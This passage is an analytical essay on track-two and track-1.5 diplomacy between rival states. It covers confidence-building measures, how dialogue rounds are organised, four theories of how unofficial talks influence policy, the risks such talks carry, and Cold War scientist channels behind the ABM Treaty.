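# Track-two institutes and think-tank networks as confidence-building channels between rival states

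## What track-two institutes do and how a dialogue works

Track-two diplomacy is unofficial policy discussion between people from rival states, mostly scholars and retired officials, who cannot commit their governments. Think tanks and universities usually run the meetings. Sarah Beran, who was the top China official on President Biden's National Security Council, gave an example in *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*, a September 2026 NPR report carried by KPBS. After China broke off military talks with the United States in 2022, she and her colleagues used track-two meetings to float ideas about the level at which talks might resume and the topics they might cover. They then negotiated the resumption through official channels.

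A professor or a retired general can offer a proposal over dinner as a personal idea, and the other side can reject it without the consequences that would follow if an official had made it in a government's name. Whether such talks change what governments do seems to depend on how independently an institute can think from its own government, whether that government still listens to it, and whether the meetings continue for years.

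### Tracks one, 1.5 and two

Track one is official diplomacy, in which ministers, diplomats and officers speak for their states. Track two is unofficial dialogue in which no participant speaks for a state. Track 1.5 talks are also unofficial, but serving officials attend them, usually in a private capacity, so that nothing they say binds their ministry. *Multi-Track Diplomacy Explained*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington non-profit, defines the tracks in roughly this way. So does Santoro (2022), in *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues*, though he adds that people use the labels differently.

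In practice, track 1.5 and track two differ little. *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy*, a donor guide from Founders Pledge, a non-profit that has funded several US–China dialogues, says the term "track 1.5" has little use because Chinese participants attend only with the Communist Party's permission and both sides usually brief their governments afterwards, whether or not an official was present. Still, a serving official who attends hears the other side first hand, whereas in track two a participant has to relay the message and find someone willing to hear it.

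The term "track two" dates from *Foreign Policy According to Freud* (Davidson and Montville, 1981), an article on the psychology of violent conflict in the magazine *Foreign Policy*. Joseph Montville, an American diplomat, numbered the unofficial efforts after the official ones. In 2006, Montville's *Track Two Diplomacy* quoted their original definition, which described track two as "always open-minded, often altruistic" and based on "best case analysis". That definition is more hopeful than most present-day usage. By 1987 Montville had defined track two more soberly, as a process to help official leaders by exploring solutions out of public view and without bargaining for advantage, and as in no way a substitute for relations between governments.

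Later writers have mostly tried to narrow the term. The former American diplomat Harold Saunders used it for problem-solving talks about policy, a description the Rockefeller Brothers Fund adopted in a paper on Iran. The Fund takes this to mean that participants keep in regular touch with policymakers, which excludes purely academic conferences and citizen exchanges. Peter Jones, a former official who runs an India–Pakistan dialogue, draws a different boundary in the magazine Canadian Government Executive. He argues that when a government sends people to a quiet meeting with instructions, the meeting is a back channel, a discreet form of official diplomacy, and that calling it track two invites accusations of secret negotiation. Beran's case comes close to being a back channel, since the ideas being circulated came from the White House.

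Officials have never been entirely comfortable with track-two diplomacy. The Logan Act of 1799 makes it a crime for an American citizen, without authority, to deal with a foreign government in order to influence its conduct in a dispute with the United States. In his foreword to *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice*, George Shultz recalled that as Secretary of State he more than once had his department tell a foreign government that Washington had nothing to do with some unofficial initiative. He came to view such initiatives more favorably after leaving office. But Jones (2015), in the same book, cites a study of American officials' attitudes almost twenty years after Montville's early work that found the old suspicion largely intact.

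### Confidence-building measures

Much of the discussion in these dialogues is about confidence-building measures (CBMs). A CBM is a step that reduces a rival's uncertainty about one's actions or intentions, whether or not it removes any weapons.

The usual example is in the *Final Act* of the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE). Thirty-five states signed it in Helsinki in 1975. A large military exercise can look to a neighbouring state like the start of an invasion, so the signatories agreed to notify one another of any manoeuvre in Europe involving more than 25,000 troops. They would do so at least 21 days before it began, or as early as possible if they arranged it at shorter notice. The notice would give the exercise's general purpose, the states involved, the type and number of forces, the area and the expected dates. A state whose territory extended beyond Europe,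 which chiefly meant the Soviet Union, had to give notice only of manoeuvres within 250 kilometres of its frontiers with other European participants.

The OSCE, the CSCE's successor, describes the Final Act as politically but not legally binding, and the Act's text makes notification of military exercises voluntary. But states did give notice, and Hansard (1976) records a Foreign Office minister telling the British Parliament in January 1976 that Britain and its NATO allies had already notified seven exercises, including every one above the threshold. This suggests that some of the seven were too small for the Act to call for notification.

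CBMs come in four main types:

- **Information** measures tell the other side something, as advance notice and exchanges of military data do.
- **Communication** measures keep a line open for a crisis. The Defense Telephone Link between Washington and Beijing is one.
- **Constraint** measures limit what forces may do, for instance by keeping large exercises away from a border.
- **Verification** measures let the other side check, through observers or inspections.

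Helsinki was mostly about information. It also provided weak verification, since states undertook to invite observers to manoeuvres but each host decided how many to invite and on what terms. It did not limit the size of manoeuvres, so a state could exercise with half a million men as long as it announced this.

Only governments can put confidence-building measures into force, but an institute can devise one, try it out on people from the other side and pass it on. Dalia Dassa Kaye's 2007 RAND monograph *Talking to the Enemy* lists several measures between India and Pakistan that participants first discussed in track-two forums and the two governments later adopted, including notice of ballistic missile tests, notice of exercises, and constraints on exercises along the border. People also call a dialogue itself confidence-building, in the looser sense that those who attend come away less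 unsure of the other side, but that claim needs different evidence.

### One round, step by step

One example is the China-US Strategic Nuclear Dynamics Dialogue, a track 1.5 series that ran from 2004 to 2019. According to Pacific Forum (2024), which hosted the series, the Americans wanted to learn what China sought and feared in nuclear matters, including which subjects its experts would not discuss and why, and to lay a foundation for official talks.

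A round starts with two hosts, in this case the Pacific Forum, a research institute in Honolulu, and the China Foundation for International and Strategic Studies in Beijing. The meetings alternated between Beijing and Hawaii. The choice of counterpart institute is probably an organiser's most consequential decision, because the counterpart selects the people on its own side. If it has poor connections, the visitors may have excellent conversations with experts whom their own government doesn't consult. Many dialogues, especially those on civil or ethnic conflicts, also have an impartial third party who convenes the meeting and steers the discussion.

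Organisers next choose the participants. Shultz wanted people "to whom others will listen when they come home", which usually means retired ministers, ambassadors and generals, alongside a few specialists. Relying on such people limits fresh thinking, a trade-off that Herman Kraft named the autonomy dilemma. Organisers also try to match ranks across the table. Kaye, in her RAND study, argues for inviting some people hostile to the whole exercise because they may hold office later. The number of participants varies widely. Jones describes the typical workshop as small and informal, but according to Pacific Forum's *A Realistic Way Forward for the US-China Strategic Nuclear Relationship*, the eleventh round of the nuclear dialogue brought some 80 experts, officials, officers and observers to Beijing, all in their private capacity.

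A dialogue session usually costs between $100,000 and $300,000, according to Founders Pledge, mainly for hotel and conference rooms and for briefings before and after. Founders Pledge also defends paying for business-class flights and subsidised drinks, since senior people tend to expect such flights and to talk more freely after a drink. The money comes from foundations and governments. Jones says conveners should refuse money that comes with conditions and be open about who is paying. Two American defence bodies supported the Beijing round. *Check your expectations*, the report on that round by Cossa, Glosserman and Santoro, carries a notice that its opinions do not necessarily represent US government policy, though Chinese participants may still wonder what the Pentagon expected in return for its support.

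Before a dialogue begins, the hosts set a rule on quotation, usually the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. Pugwash (2019), an organisation of scientists concerned with nuclear weapons, followed a rule of this kind in its report on an arms-control meeting in Shanghai, which summarised the discussion without attributing remarks to individuals. The rule protects participants from their own side as much as from the other, since a retired officer who questions his country's doctrine would not want the press to report it.

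The sessions work through short papers or a scenario, an invented crisis in which each side explains how its government would probably react. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank that runs dialogues with China, told NPR that the result is "a sort of road map" of likely actions and reactions. The formal sessions may be the least informative part. Organisers and participants who spoke to Founders Pledge repeatedly mentioned the coffee breaks and the bar. They said Chinese participants often read out a prepared statement in the meeting room and speak more candidly outside it, probably because formal sessions are easy to monitor and a participant may need to put the official position on record before saying anything else. Visitors also learn from watching who defers to whom.

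Some rounds produce a joint text. CSIS's *European Trilateral Track 2 Nuclear Dialogues* (2020) is a consensus statement from experts in three allied countries, the United States, Britain and France. Most of the experts were former senior officials, and their institutes had been convening them for twelve years. Hosts of dialogues between rivals often settle for less than a joint text. The Shanghai meeting did not seek consensus, and Cossa and his co-authors published their account of the Beijing round under the heading "US Perspectives". Samm Sacks, a specialist on Chinese technology who took part in several dialogues in China in the summer of 2026, told KPBS's readers that people speak more frankly when they don't have to reach a consensus that would become public.

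After a dialogue, participants go home and report what they heard, which one former American official described as debriefing old colleagues over a beer. Both sides expect this, and both expect intelligence officers to take an interest. An interviewee told Founders Pledge that some dialogues were "stacked with collectors" from China's Ministry of State Security. A careful organiser will question the home side's participants afterwards to separate credible information from what may have been planted. The movement of ideas and information from a dialogue into policy is called transfer, and it is haphazard. In South Asia, Kaye found no established means of transfer beyond informal and ad hoc contacts. Officials also may not want the help. Jones says that outside ideas complicate their lives and that they fear losing control of an issue. Officials also send ideas into dialogues, as in Beran's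 case, by asking participants to try them out so that a rejection embarrasses nobody.

Participants end a meeting by arranging the next one. Jones counts continuity among the defining features of track two, which he treats as a process rather than a one-off workshop. A standing programme has a lasting host, regular meetings and a core of returning participants. Founders Pledge suggests that the early meetings in a series are spent mostly on exchanging information, and that joint work on a problem becomes possible later. It concludes that donors should commit for several years. The argument is plausible, though people who run dialogues benefit if donors accept it.

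### The institutes and how they organise

Institutes differ in how close they are to the state. Privately funded ones depend on money from foundations and individual donors. They can choose their own subjects and say what they like, but officials are not obliged to talk to them. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) broadly fits this description.

Other institutes depend on public money but keep some freedom over what they write. The Center for Global Security Research, which published Roberts's (2020) review of the US–China nuclear dialogues in *Taking Stock*, is part of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which works under contract to the US Department of Energy. RAND is formally independent, but the division behind Kaye's monograph does research for the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the intelligence community and allied governments. Both institutes have readers in government, and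 both need to keep their government clients.

Finally, an institute can be part of a ministry, as the China Institute of International Studies is part of the Chinese foreign ministry. A visitor there can be fairly confident that a message will reach officials, but less confident of hearing views that differ from the officials' own.

These categories don't fit every country equally well. Founders Pledge treats it as well known that nominally non-governmental Chinese participants have close ties to the party-state, so an American institute with no official role may be talking to a Chinese one that partly represents the state. This can make the exchange uneven. Santoro, drawing on the nuclear dialogue, judged that Chinese participants typically shared much less than Americans did. He attributed this partly to China's smaller arsenal and its policy of ambiguity. He still thought the United States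 gained greatly, because China publishes so little on the subject and there were no official talks.

Most dialogues are either bilateral series or part of a multilateral forum or network. A bilateral series can fit its agenda and guest list to one relationship, but it is easy to interrupt. The American side suspended the Pacific Forum's nuclear dialogue with Chinese experts in 2019, and it resumed only about five years later, as track two, with a grant on which Founders Pledge had advised. A multilateral forum is harder for one member to close. *The Northeast Asia Cooperation Dialogue Convenes for the 28th Year* (Shingler, 2020) records that when this track 1.5 forum, which dates from 1993, met in July 2020, participants from the United States, China, Russia, Japan and South Korea attended but North Korea did not. The most elaborate arrangement is a permanent network, in which each country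 has its own committee and the committees share a programme of work. The leading example is the Council for Security Cooperation in the Asia Pacific (CSCAP), which research institutes founded in 1993. A network of that size moves slowly, and its members have to find subjects that all of them will discuss.

### Why the results are hard to establish

Confidentiality lets participants speak freely, but it also keeps outsiders from checking what a dialogue achieved. Most accounts of success come from people who organised the dialogue, attended it or paid for it, and who want it to continue. Founders Pledge, itself a funder, concedes that self-promotion makes some of the best-known claims difficult to evaluate. Governments could settle many of these claims but seldom say where an idea came from. An official who takes up a proposal has strong reasons to present it as the ministry's own, particularly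 if it arose in conversation with the other side's generals. The visible cases may also be atypical. In Shultz's experience, few people hear about good track two, while the bad kind becomes notorious.

A former US policymaker told Founders Pledge that in 2020 Chinese officials, afraid of an imminent American attack, sent signals through several track-two and track 1.5 dialogues. According to the policymaker, these signals alarmed the Pentagon enough that its leaders telephoned their Chinese counterparts to reassure them. Other accounts describe a similar call by General Mark Milley, then the most senior American officer. The claim that the warning first arrived through unofficial dialogues rests, in this account, on one unnamed person, who may well be right. But the Pentagon has other ways of learning that the Chinese army is nervous, and an outsider cannot tell which channel mattered.

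The Indian and Pakistani measures are hard to attribute to track-two dialogue for a different reason. Participants discussed giving notice of missile tests and exercises before the two governments agreed to do it, but European states had already been notifying one another of manoeuvres for many years, and any competent foreign ministry could have copied the idea from them.

Beran's account is better evidence than either. She was the official who received the soundings, and she names their subject and what she did with them. She is also the incoming president of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which runs several track-two dialogues, and she does not claim that the military talks would have stayed suspended without the soundings. *Track 2 Dialogues*, an evidence review from the United States Institute of Peace, finds some of the evidence on dialogues dubious and some of it missing.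 The most helpful evidence would be an internal government document in which an official takes up an idea and notes where it came from. For most recent dialogues, any such documents are still classified.

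## Theories of how unofficial talks change government policy

While the documents remain closed, anyone who claims that a dialogue changed policy should at least be able to explain how it could have, but many advocates don't try. Christian Ruhl, who wrote the Founders Pledge guide, complains that public discussions of track two invoke "shared interests" and "building trust" without explaining how either would lead a government to act differently.

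Ruhl lists seven theories of his own about how unofficial talks change policy, and the academic literature has more, but most are versions of four. Experts from several countries may come to agree on a problem and give their governments similar advice. A structured workshop may change how its participants see the other side. An institute may draft and try out proposals that officials are not yet free to make. Or the talks may convey information about a rival's intentions. Each theory depends on several steps happening in sequence, and the theories differ on how much independence and access an institute needs.

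### Experts who agree on a problem

The best-known account of expert influence is Haas's *Introduction* (1992) to a special issue of the journal *International Organization*. Haas defines an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy. Its members share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and practices for dealing with the problem. They need not be natural scientists or come from the same discipline.

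The 80 or so people who attended the Beijing round of the nuclear dialogue would not meet this definition merely because some of them met every year or two. They would have to agree on what makes a nuclear balance dangerous and on what evidence would settle an argument about it.

Leaders turn to specialists when they face a problem they don't understand, such as how to avert nuclear war or what to do about damage to the ozone layer. They may not realize they need help until a crisis occurs. The specialists explain what causes what, and their explanation shapes what the leaders see as the national interest. Some specialists take posts in ministries and international secretariats, where their view of the problem becomes routine. National policies converge if the specialists' community has members in several capitals, or if one government persuades another.

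Haas argues against scholars who treat a state's interests as given. If he is right, experts can change a government's goals as well as its methods. But expert advice often does not determine policy. Haas concedes that when the evidence is ambiguous and the experts split into factions, politics tends to settle the matter. He also describes a school of thought which holds that leaders defer only to advice that serves ends they already had. John Ikenberry's contribution to the special issue studies the British and American economists who helped to plan the post-war economy. Haas concludes from it that experts could agree only in areas removed from "the political whirl", but military relations between rivals are seldom that far from politics.

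Adler (1992) applied the theory to nuclear arms control in *The emergence of cooperation*, published in the same issue. He argues that an American community of strategists and scientists played a key role in creating an international understanding of arms control. Political leaders selected the community's ideas, institutions retained them, and the ideas then spread at home and abroad. On this account, meetings with foreign experts matter mainly for spreading an idea that one side has already worked out. Historians claim roughly this about Soviet acceptance of limits on anti-ballistic missiles.

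Adler also found that the American community consisted of several factions that agreed on some points and had opponents in common. This makes the theory more realistic, since strategists rarely agree completely, but also harder to refute, because a historian who looks for a loose coalition of experts behind a policy will usually find one.

The supporting research has a related weakness. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, observes that most of it had been limited to groups of scientists and to single case studies. A study of one success can establish that experts were active when policy changed, but it gives little evidence of how often governments ignore experts who agree. Haas's contributors tried to address this by comparing policymakers' beliefs over time, and countries where a community was active with countries where it was not. Experts who agree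 can also be wrong. Haas notes that a shared understanding can have serious unintended consequences, and cites work on the faith in offensive warfare that preceded the First World War.

Haas's theory has a further limit when applied to dialogues between rivals. It concerns knowledge of physical and social processes, such as how a missile defence would affect an opponent's calculations. Haas explicitly excludes guesses about other people's intentions, so the theory does not cover the case of an American who goes to Beijing to find out whether China would ever use nuclear weapons first over Taiwan.

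### Workshops that change how participants see the other side

John Burton, a former Australian diplomat, and Herbert Kelman, a social psychologist at Harvard, developed a method that Kelman called interactive problem solving. A small group of unofficial but well-placed people from each side meets with an impartial team of social scientists. Participants explain what their own society needs and fears, and what its leaders could accept politically. Then they look together for ideas that would meet both sides' needs.

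Burton and Kelman differed on how the results would reach governments. Rouhana, who ran workshops with Kelman, explains in his review *Interactive Conflict Resolution* that in Burton's original design, decision-makers would have chosen the participants, who would then have brought a solution back to them. Kelman chose people who could spread ideas, such as heads of think tanks, senior journalists and former high officials, and relied on their standing to reach governments.

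Kelman, in *Conflict Resolution and Reconciliation*, distinguishes settling a conflict from resolving it. A settlement reflects the two sides' relative power and lasts as long as each can monitor the other. A resolution meets needs such as security and recognition, so each side has its own reasons to keep to it. Resolution rests on what he calls working trust, a pragmatic belief that the other side has an interest in achieving and maintaining peace, which doesn't require the two sides to like each other. Christiansen (2019) sets an even lower requirement in *Diplomacy Becomes Them*, a doctoral thesis on Pugwash and on an India–Pakistan series called the Ottawa Dialogue. He argues that such meetings suspend mistrust more than they build trust, partly through a polite fiction that everyone present maintains.

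Rouhana breaks the theory into conditions an observer could check. Participants must learn something at the workshop, retain it when they go home, and use it in what they say and do there. He defines learning as coming to see the other side as a society with its own factions, understanding its constraints, and thinking of its members as human beings with political needs. He warns that many people choose to attend because they already think this way. A workshop may then get credit for attitudes its participants brought with them.

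Participants also forget what they learn in the talks. In two Israeli–Palestinian groups that met repeatedly over several years, Rouhana saw signs at each meeting that participants could not always apply earlier insights to new events, particularly when relations outside the meetings were bad. At home they heard only their own side's explanation of each incident. Kelman argues that new attitudes form alongside the old ones without replacing them, so a change in circumstances can bring the old ones back at full strength. Even participants who remember everything may decide that it is safer to keep quiet, which is probably the most common way the process fails.

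It's unclear how well this theory applies to great powers. Kelman worked mainly on conflicts in which each group denies the other's identity as a people, and the United States and China have no such quarrel. Ruhl chooses not to rely on the psychological research showing that contact between groups reduces prejudice, because he thinks prejudice may matter little compared with real conflicts of interest and nobody has shown how changing a few individuals changes a nation. His objection seems right when contact only makes participants like each other more, but weaker when it helps them understand each other. According to Ruhl, Chinese participants sometimes overestimate how far the American executive can direct Congress or the press. A participant who loses that belief can interpret American behaviour better, whether or not he likes Americans any more than before.

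### Drafting what officials cannot yet propose

An institute can also be useful without changing anyone's mind, by doing preparatory work for officials who already want an agreement. These officials may lack the time or technical staff to prepare one, or be unable to meet the other side for political reasons. Ruhl calls this help a "diplomatic subsidy", borrowing from a theory of lobbying in which lobbyists mostly help legislators who already agree with them by doing some of their work.

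An agreement on giving notice of military exercises needs details like those in the Helsinki Final Act, such as a troop threshold. An institute can write a draft and ask retired officers from both armies to look for loopholes. Participants from the other side object to some clauses, and the organisers revise them. A participant then gives the revised draft to an official, who puts it forward when the government is ready to use it.

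Sometimes the proposal starts with officials, as in Beran's case. One of Ruhl's interviewees would call this a trial balloon. Whether or not the proposal starts with officials, the other side's reaction is useful only if its participants know what their government would tolerate.

For *Oslo and Its Aftermath*, Çuhadar and Dayton (2012) inventoried 79 Israeli–Palestinian projects held between 1992 and 2004, interviewed organisers and ran two workshops with them. The organisers had firm but unvalidated beliefs about when ideas reach officials, and they did little planning to get their own ideas adopted. Projects aimed at producing political proposals became much less common after the second intifada began in 2000, while projects aimed at building relationships continued at about the same rate. A likely explanation is that drafting proposals has little point when official negotiations have stopped.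 An institute can prepare a good text but can't create the political opening for it, and most drafts probably fail for lack of one.

Kraft's autonomy dilemma also applies to drafting. Christiansen found in both of his cases that participants who stayed close to power tended not to challenge official positions and often repeated their governments' disputes. Such participants can still help officials who lack only time, since a competent draft is useful even if the idea is unoriginal. But an institute that thinks exactly as officials do has little to offer when they have been deadlocked for years over familiar ideas.

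### Carrying information about intentions

States often arm because they can't tell whether a rival's preparations are defensive. The rival sees the new weapons and responds by arming too, and both end up less secure even if neither wanted a fight. Scholars call this the security dilemma. In principle, dialogue could interrupt it by giving each side better information about the other.

Ruhl's example is the Soviet biological weapons programme. After the Nixon administration renounced biological weapons, Soviet decision-makers apparently suspected a trick. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the programme who later defected, wrote that they took the continuing defensive research at Fort Detrick in Maryland as a sign of hidden offensive work. The Soviet Union went on to build the largest biological weapons programme in history. Ruhl suggests that more contact between experts might have prevented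 this. Perhaps, but leaders who disbelieved a public renunciation and then a treaty could easily have disbelieved assurances from visiting scientists too.

For information from unofficial talks to affect policy, a participant must know something about their government's intentions and convey it, deliberately or not. A listener must judge whether to believe it, then report it at home. Analysts there must compare it with other evidence, and a leader must revise an estimate and act on it. The difficult part is deciding whether to believe the message, because a state planning an attack has at least as much reason to send reassuring messages as a state that isn't. Ruhl cites a Reuters report that Chinese delegates at the resumed Pacific Forum dialogue said China would not resort to nuclear threats over Taiwan, but adds that such claims need careful examination.

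An illustration with invented numbers may help to show how much a reassurance is worth. Suppose a state gives even odds that its rival has no plan to attack. At a dialogue it meets an expert from the rival country who is independent of his government and well informed about it. If there is no plan, he offers reassurance 90% of the time. If there is a plan, he still does so 30% of the time, because he has misread the situation or prefers not to say. By Bayes' rule, the state's belief that there is no plan should become

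0.5 × 0.90 / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.30) = 0.75

The expert reassures his listeners in 90 of 100 cases without a plan and 30 of 100 cases with one, so 90 of his 120 reassurances are true.

If the speaker is instead a spokesman whom the government controls, he is very well connected, but he offers reassurance 95% of the time when there is no plan and 90% of the time when there is one. His reassurance therefore raises belief that there is no plan only from 50% to 51%. A third speaker is independent but knows what his government is doing only a third of the time. When informed, he behaves like the first expert, and otherwise he offers reassurance 90% of the time whether or not there is a plan. He therefore offers reassurance 70% of the time when there is a plan, and hearing it raises belief only to 56%.

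| Speaker | Reassures if no plan | Reassures if plan | Belief in "no plan" after reassurance | Belief in "no plan" without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent and informed | 90% | 30% | 75% | 12.5% |
| Controlled spokesman | 95% | 90% | 51% | 33% |
| Independent, informed a third of the time | 90% | 70% | 56% | 25% |

A reassurance changes belief little unless the speaker has both independence and access. However, even a controlled spokesman can be informative when he fails to give the reassurance expected of him. The last column shows that this failure moves belief by 17 percentage points, compared with one point when he gives the reassurance.

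Further meetings can introduce the listener to a second informed expert with independent sources, whose reassurance would raise his belief from 75% to 90%. Ten spokesmen with the same instructions are worth about as much as one. Meetings over several years also help the listener judge which kind of speaker he is hearing. If he thinks the speaker is equally likely to be the informed expert or the controlled spokesman, a reassurance brings his belief to 61%. Knowing the speaker better would move it towards 75% if the speaker seems to be the expert, or 51% if he seems to be the spokesman.

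The example is probably too favorable to dialogues, because in it the expert has the same access whether or not an attack is planned. A government preparing a surprise attack would tell as few people as possible, so an expert who is usually well informed might know nothing about it. Dialogues may therefore be better at conveying things that change slowly, such as what a government fears or how it understands deterrence, than at ruling out a particular attack.

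### Transfer and the re-entry dilemma

In all four accounts, unofficial talks change policy only if participants are listened to when they return home. Kelman thought that his workshops had contributed to the 1993 Oslo accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization by preparing people who could negotiate productively, supplying information and ideas, and helping to create a political atmosphere in which a new relationship was possible. Rouhana, his collaborator, writes that there is no clear empirical evidence for these claims.

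The categories of people, ideas and atmosphere still help describe transfer from talks to policy, because each moves at a different speed. A participant can put an idea in a memo the week after a meeting. A participant who might one day hold office may have to wait for an election, and by then nobody can be sure which of their opinions came from the dialogue. Changes in atmosphere are slower still and almost impossible to attribute to the talks. A participant in one US–China dialogue also told the news site DefenseScoop that the other side's intelligence officers are a faster way to deliver a message, since they write it up and send it straight to their government.

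Participants who return with new views face what specialists call the re-entry problem. Their own side may accuse them of siding with the enemy, or stop listening to them. Rouhana notes that people who foresee this tend to repackage what they learned and hedge it with qualifications until it loses much of its effect. Kelman warned organisers against letting participants become too cohesive, since that could damage their ideas and their influence on their leaders.

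*An Easy Coalition*, a study of Israeli–Palestinian track-two talks, found that participants came to share a "peace camp" identity. This reduced the bias between them, which is a usual measure of successful contact between groups. But it also contributed to making them less able to represent the needs and claims of their own nations, and so less able to produce ideas that their publics would accept.

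The dilemma affects whom organisers should invite. A retired general known as a hawk who comes home slightly less worried about the other side will probably have more influence than a long-standing advocate of cooperation who comes home delighted. This also supports Kaye's advice to include some people who dislike the exercise. The dilemma complicates the case for continuity too. Regular meetings counteract forgetting, but the same people meeting for ten years may become the cohesive group that Kelman feared. Organisers could replace some participants each year, but participants would then know each other less well and find it harder to judge a speaker.

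### How dialogues can do harm

Unofficial talks can spread bad information and ideas as well as good ones. Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track 2 Diplomacy*, a summary of Ruhl's guide, lists four dangers: intelligence collection, disinformation, other influence operations, and interference with official diplomacy.

Intelligence collection can be as simple as a friendly question over coffee that a specialist answers too fully. Ruhl thinks it may even be beneficial, since an intelligence agency that reports on a dialogue quickly passes its contents to decision-makers. That benefit applies to reassurances but not to technical secrets, which are a particular worry when the subject is AI capabilities.

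A delegation might spread disinformation by exaggerating what its country's weapons can do, and the listeners' government might then spend more on its own weapons. The opposite danger is that a delegation falsely reassures its listeners. In the worked example, a state that mistakes the controlled spokesman for an independent expert will be 75% confident that there is no plan, when the evidence justifies only 51% confidence.

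During the Cold War, the KGB and the East German Stasi ran influence operations by funding Western peace movements and placing agents in them. Even an unfounded suspicion of such an operation can do damage, because officials will not read memos from people they suspect. One Reagan administration official described Pugwash's leaders as "an unwitting tool of the Kremlin, if not worse". Ruhl suggests that money for dialogues come from neutral countries where possible, and that organisers ask the other side what it thinks of a problem instead of telling it what to do.

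Official diplomacy suffers when a government mistakes a private suggestion for an offer. If a former ambassador suggests that his country could accept a limit on its forces, the other side may refuse anything less in official talks, even if his government never considered it.

Ruhl proposes six safeguards:

- Warn participants beforehand that their counterparts may report everything they hear.
- Question participants afterwards about which claims to believe.
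- Keep the relevant governments informed.
- Choose organisers with high standards of evidence.
- Put some topics off limits.
- Ask for evidence when someone makes a factual claim, and tell officials when none was forthcoming.

Ruhl's suggestions are sensible and mostly cheap, and organisers can carry out most of them without help. But he doesn't present evidence on how well they work, and some of them weaken what makes a dialogue useful. An organiser who keeps a ministry fully informed gives up some independence from it, and a cautious list of forbidden topics might include the ones most worth discussing. Ruhl also suggests comparing reports from several dialogues, which would help to show whether repeated reassurances reflect independent judgements or a single set of instructions, but he says organisers currently coordinate very little.

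### Predictions that evidence could test

All four theories predict that a dialogue without access to government will achieve little. Their predictions about independence and repeated meetings differ, so different findings would count against each theory.

| Theory | Independence | Access | Repeated meetings | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert agreement | Essential, so that advice follows the evidence | Essential, and strongest when experts hold government posts | Help experts to agree and spread their ideas | Governments ignore well-placed experts who agree |
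| Workshops | Participants must be free to rethink but still speak for their own side | Influence at home can substitute for direct access to officials | Counteract forgetting, but may create too cohesive a group | Participants' views change but nothing they do afterwards changes |
| Drafting | Matters mainly when officials are out of ideas | Essential on both sides | Help with revision, though one meeting may be enough | Officials had the same proposal before the dialogue |
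| Information | Essential for credibility | The speaker must know and the listener must be able to report | Help listeners to judge speakers | Assessments at home don't change after credible reports |

If institutes that work closely with their foreign ministries regularly get proposals adopted, that would support the drafting theory. It would provide little support for the theory that dialogues carry credible information, since the institutes' participants may be repeating a government line.

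Interruptions to dialogues offer another way to compare these theories. If dialogues mainly carry information, an interruption should soon leave governments worse informed about each other, unless they have other sources. If dialogues mainly change how participants see the other side, the effect should fade over months or years as people forget. Under the expert-agreement theory, the effect should fade most slowly because, according to Haas, the institutions that experts help to build can sustain cooperation long afterwards. If dialogues mainly draft proposals for official talks, an interruption might make little difference when those talks have stopped too, since no negotiators would be there to use the drafts.

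## Archives and memoirs: Soviet and American scientists in the Cold War

Governments have released far more documents about the Cold War than about recent dialogues, so historians can sometimes check what participants in unofficial talks later claimed. The fullest attempt is Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999), a study of Soviet policy on nuclear testing, missile defence and conventional forces. Evangelista, a political scientist, worked in Russian archives and interviewed Russian and Western activists and policymakers. He concludes that networks of scientists and activists were at times crucial to Soviet policy because they brought information and ideas into a closed society.

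The best-known case is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up nationwide defences against ballistic missiles. Each could keep one defended site around its capital and another around a field of long-range missiles, and in 1974 they cut this to one site each. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. In the usual account, American scientists worked out why missile defences were dangerous and convinced Soviet colleagues in private meetings, and the Soviet scientists then convinced their leaders. There is evidence for each step, but it is weaker for the later steps and weakest for the Soviet scientists' influence on their leaders.

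### The channels

The Pugwash Conferences began in 1957, when 22 scientists, four of them from the Soviet Union, met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. The businessman Cyrus Eaton paid for the meeting. The scientists were responding to a 1955 manifesto by Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein warning of the dangers of nuclear war. Soviet and American scientists had almost nowhere else to discuss nuclear weapons together. The Dartmouth Conferences, begun in 1960, brought together prominent citizens from a wider range of occupations. Lecture slides from ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste, list them among the main unofficial channels of the period.

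Participants at the 1960 Pugwash conference in Moscow suggested a smaller American–Soviet group for detailed work on weapons. According to *RG XXI-B*, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' guide to the group's papers, the Ford Foundation began funding the project, led by the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty, in 1963. The first joint meeting, informal and off the record, took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in June 1964. The Doty group continued until 1975.

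A later channel was the Committee on International Security and Arms Control (CISAC) of the US National Academy of Sciences. It began meeting a counterpart group from the Soviet Academy in June 1981, according to Physics Today, and its members included physicists who had advised the US government on nuclear weapons. CISAC was formed too late to influence the ABM Treaty, but Evgeny Velikhov, a Soviet physicist who took part in its talks, became an adviser to Mikhail Gorbachev.

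### Why missile defence worried the Americans

Most of the Soviet scientists initially thought a weapon that only shoots down other weapons was harmless, but their American colleagues had two objections.

One concerned the arms race. If one side builds interceptors, the other can restore its ability to retaliate by adding warheads and decoys, which cost less than the interceptors needed to stop them. Both sides spend more and neither is safer. This was already happening when the Doty group met in Moscow in December 1967. In *U.S.-Soviet Discussions*, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' record of that meeting, the weapons analyst George Rathjens tells the Soviet participants that the United States was putting several warheads on each missile in response to Soviet missile defences, and allows that this might be an overreaction.

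The other objection was that missile defenses could make a crisis more dangerous. Suppose, for illustration, that each side has 1,000 missiles and enough interceptors to stop 200. Against an all-out attack the interceptors are nearly useless, since 800 missiles would get through. But a country that struck first and destroyed 800 of its rival's missiles on the ground would face only 200 in reply, and might hope to stop them all. The rival can make the same calculation, so each has a reason to fire first. This danger arises if leaders believe the interceptors work, even if they don't.

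### Persuading the Soviet scientists

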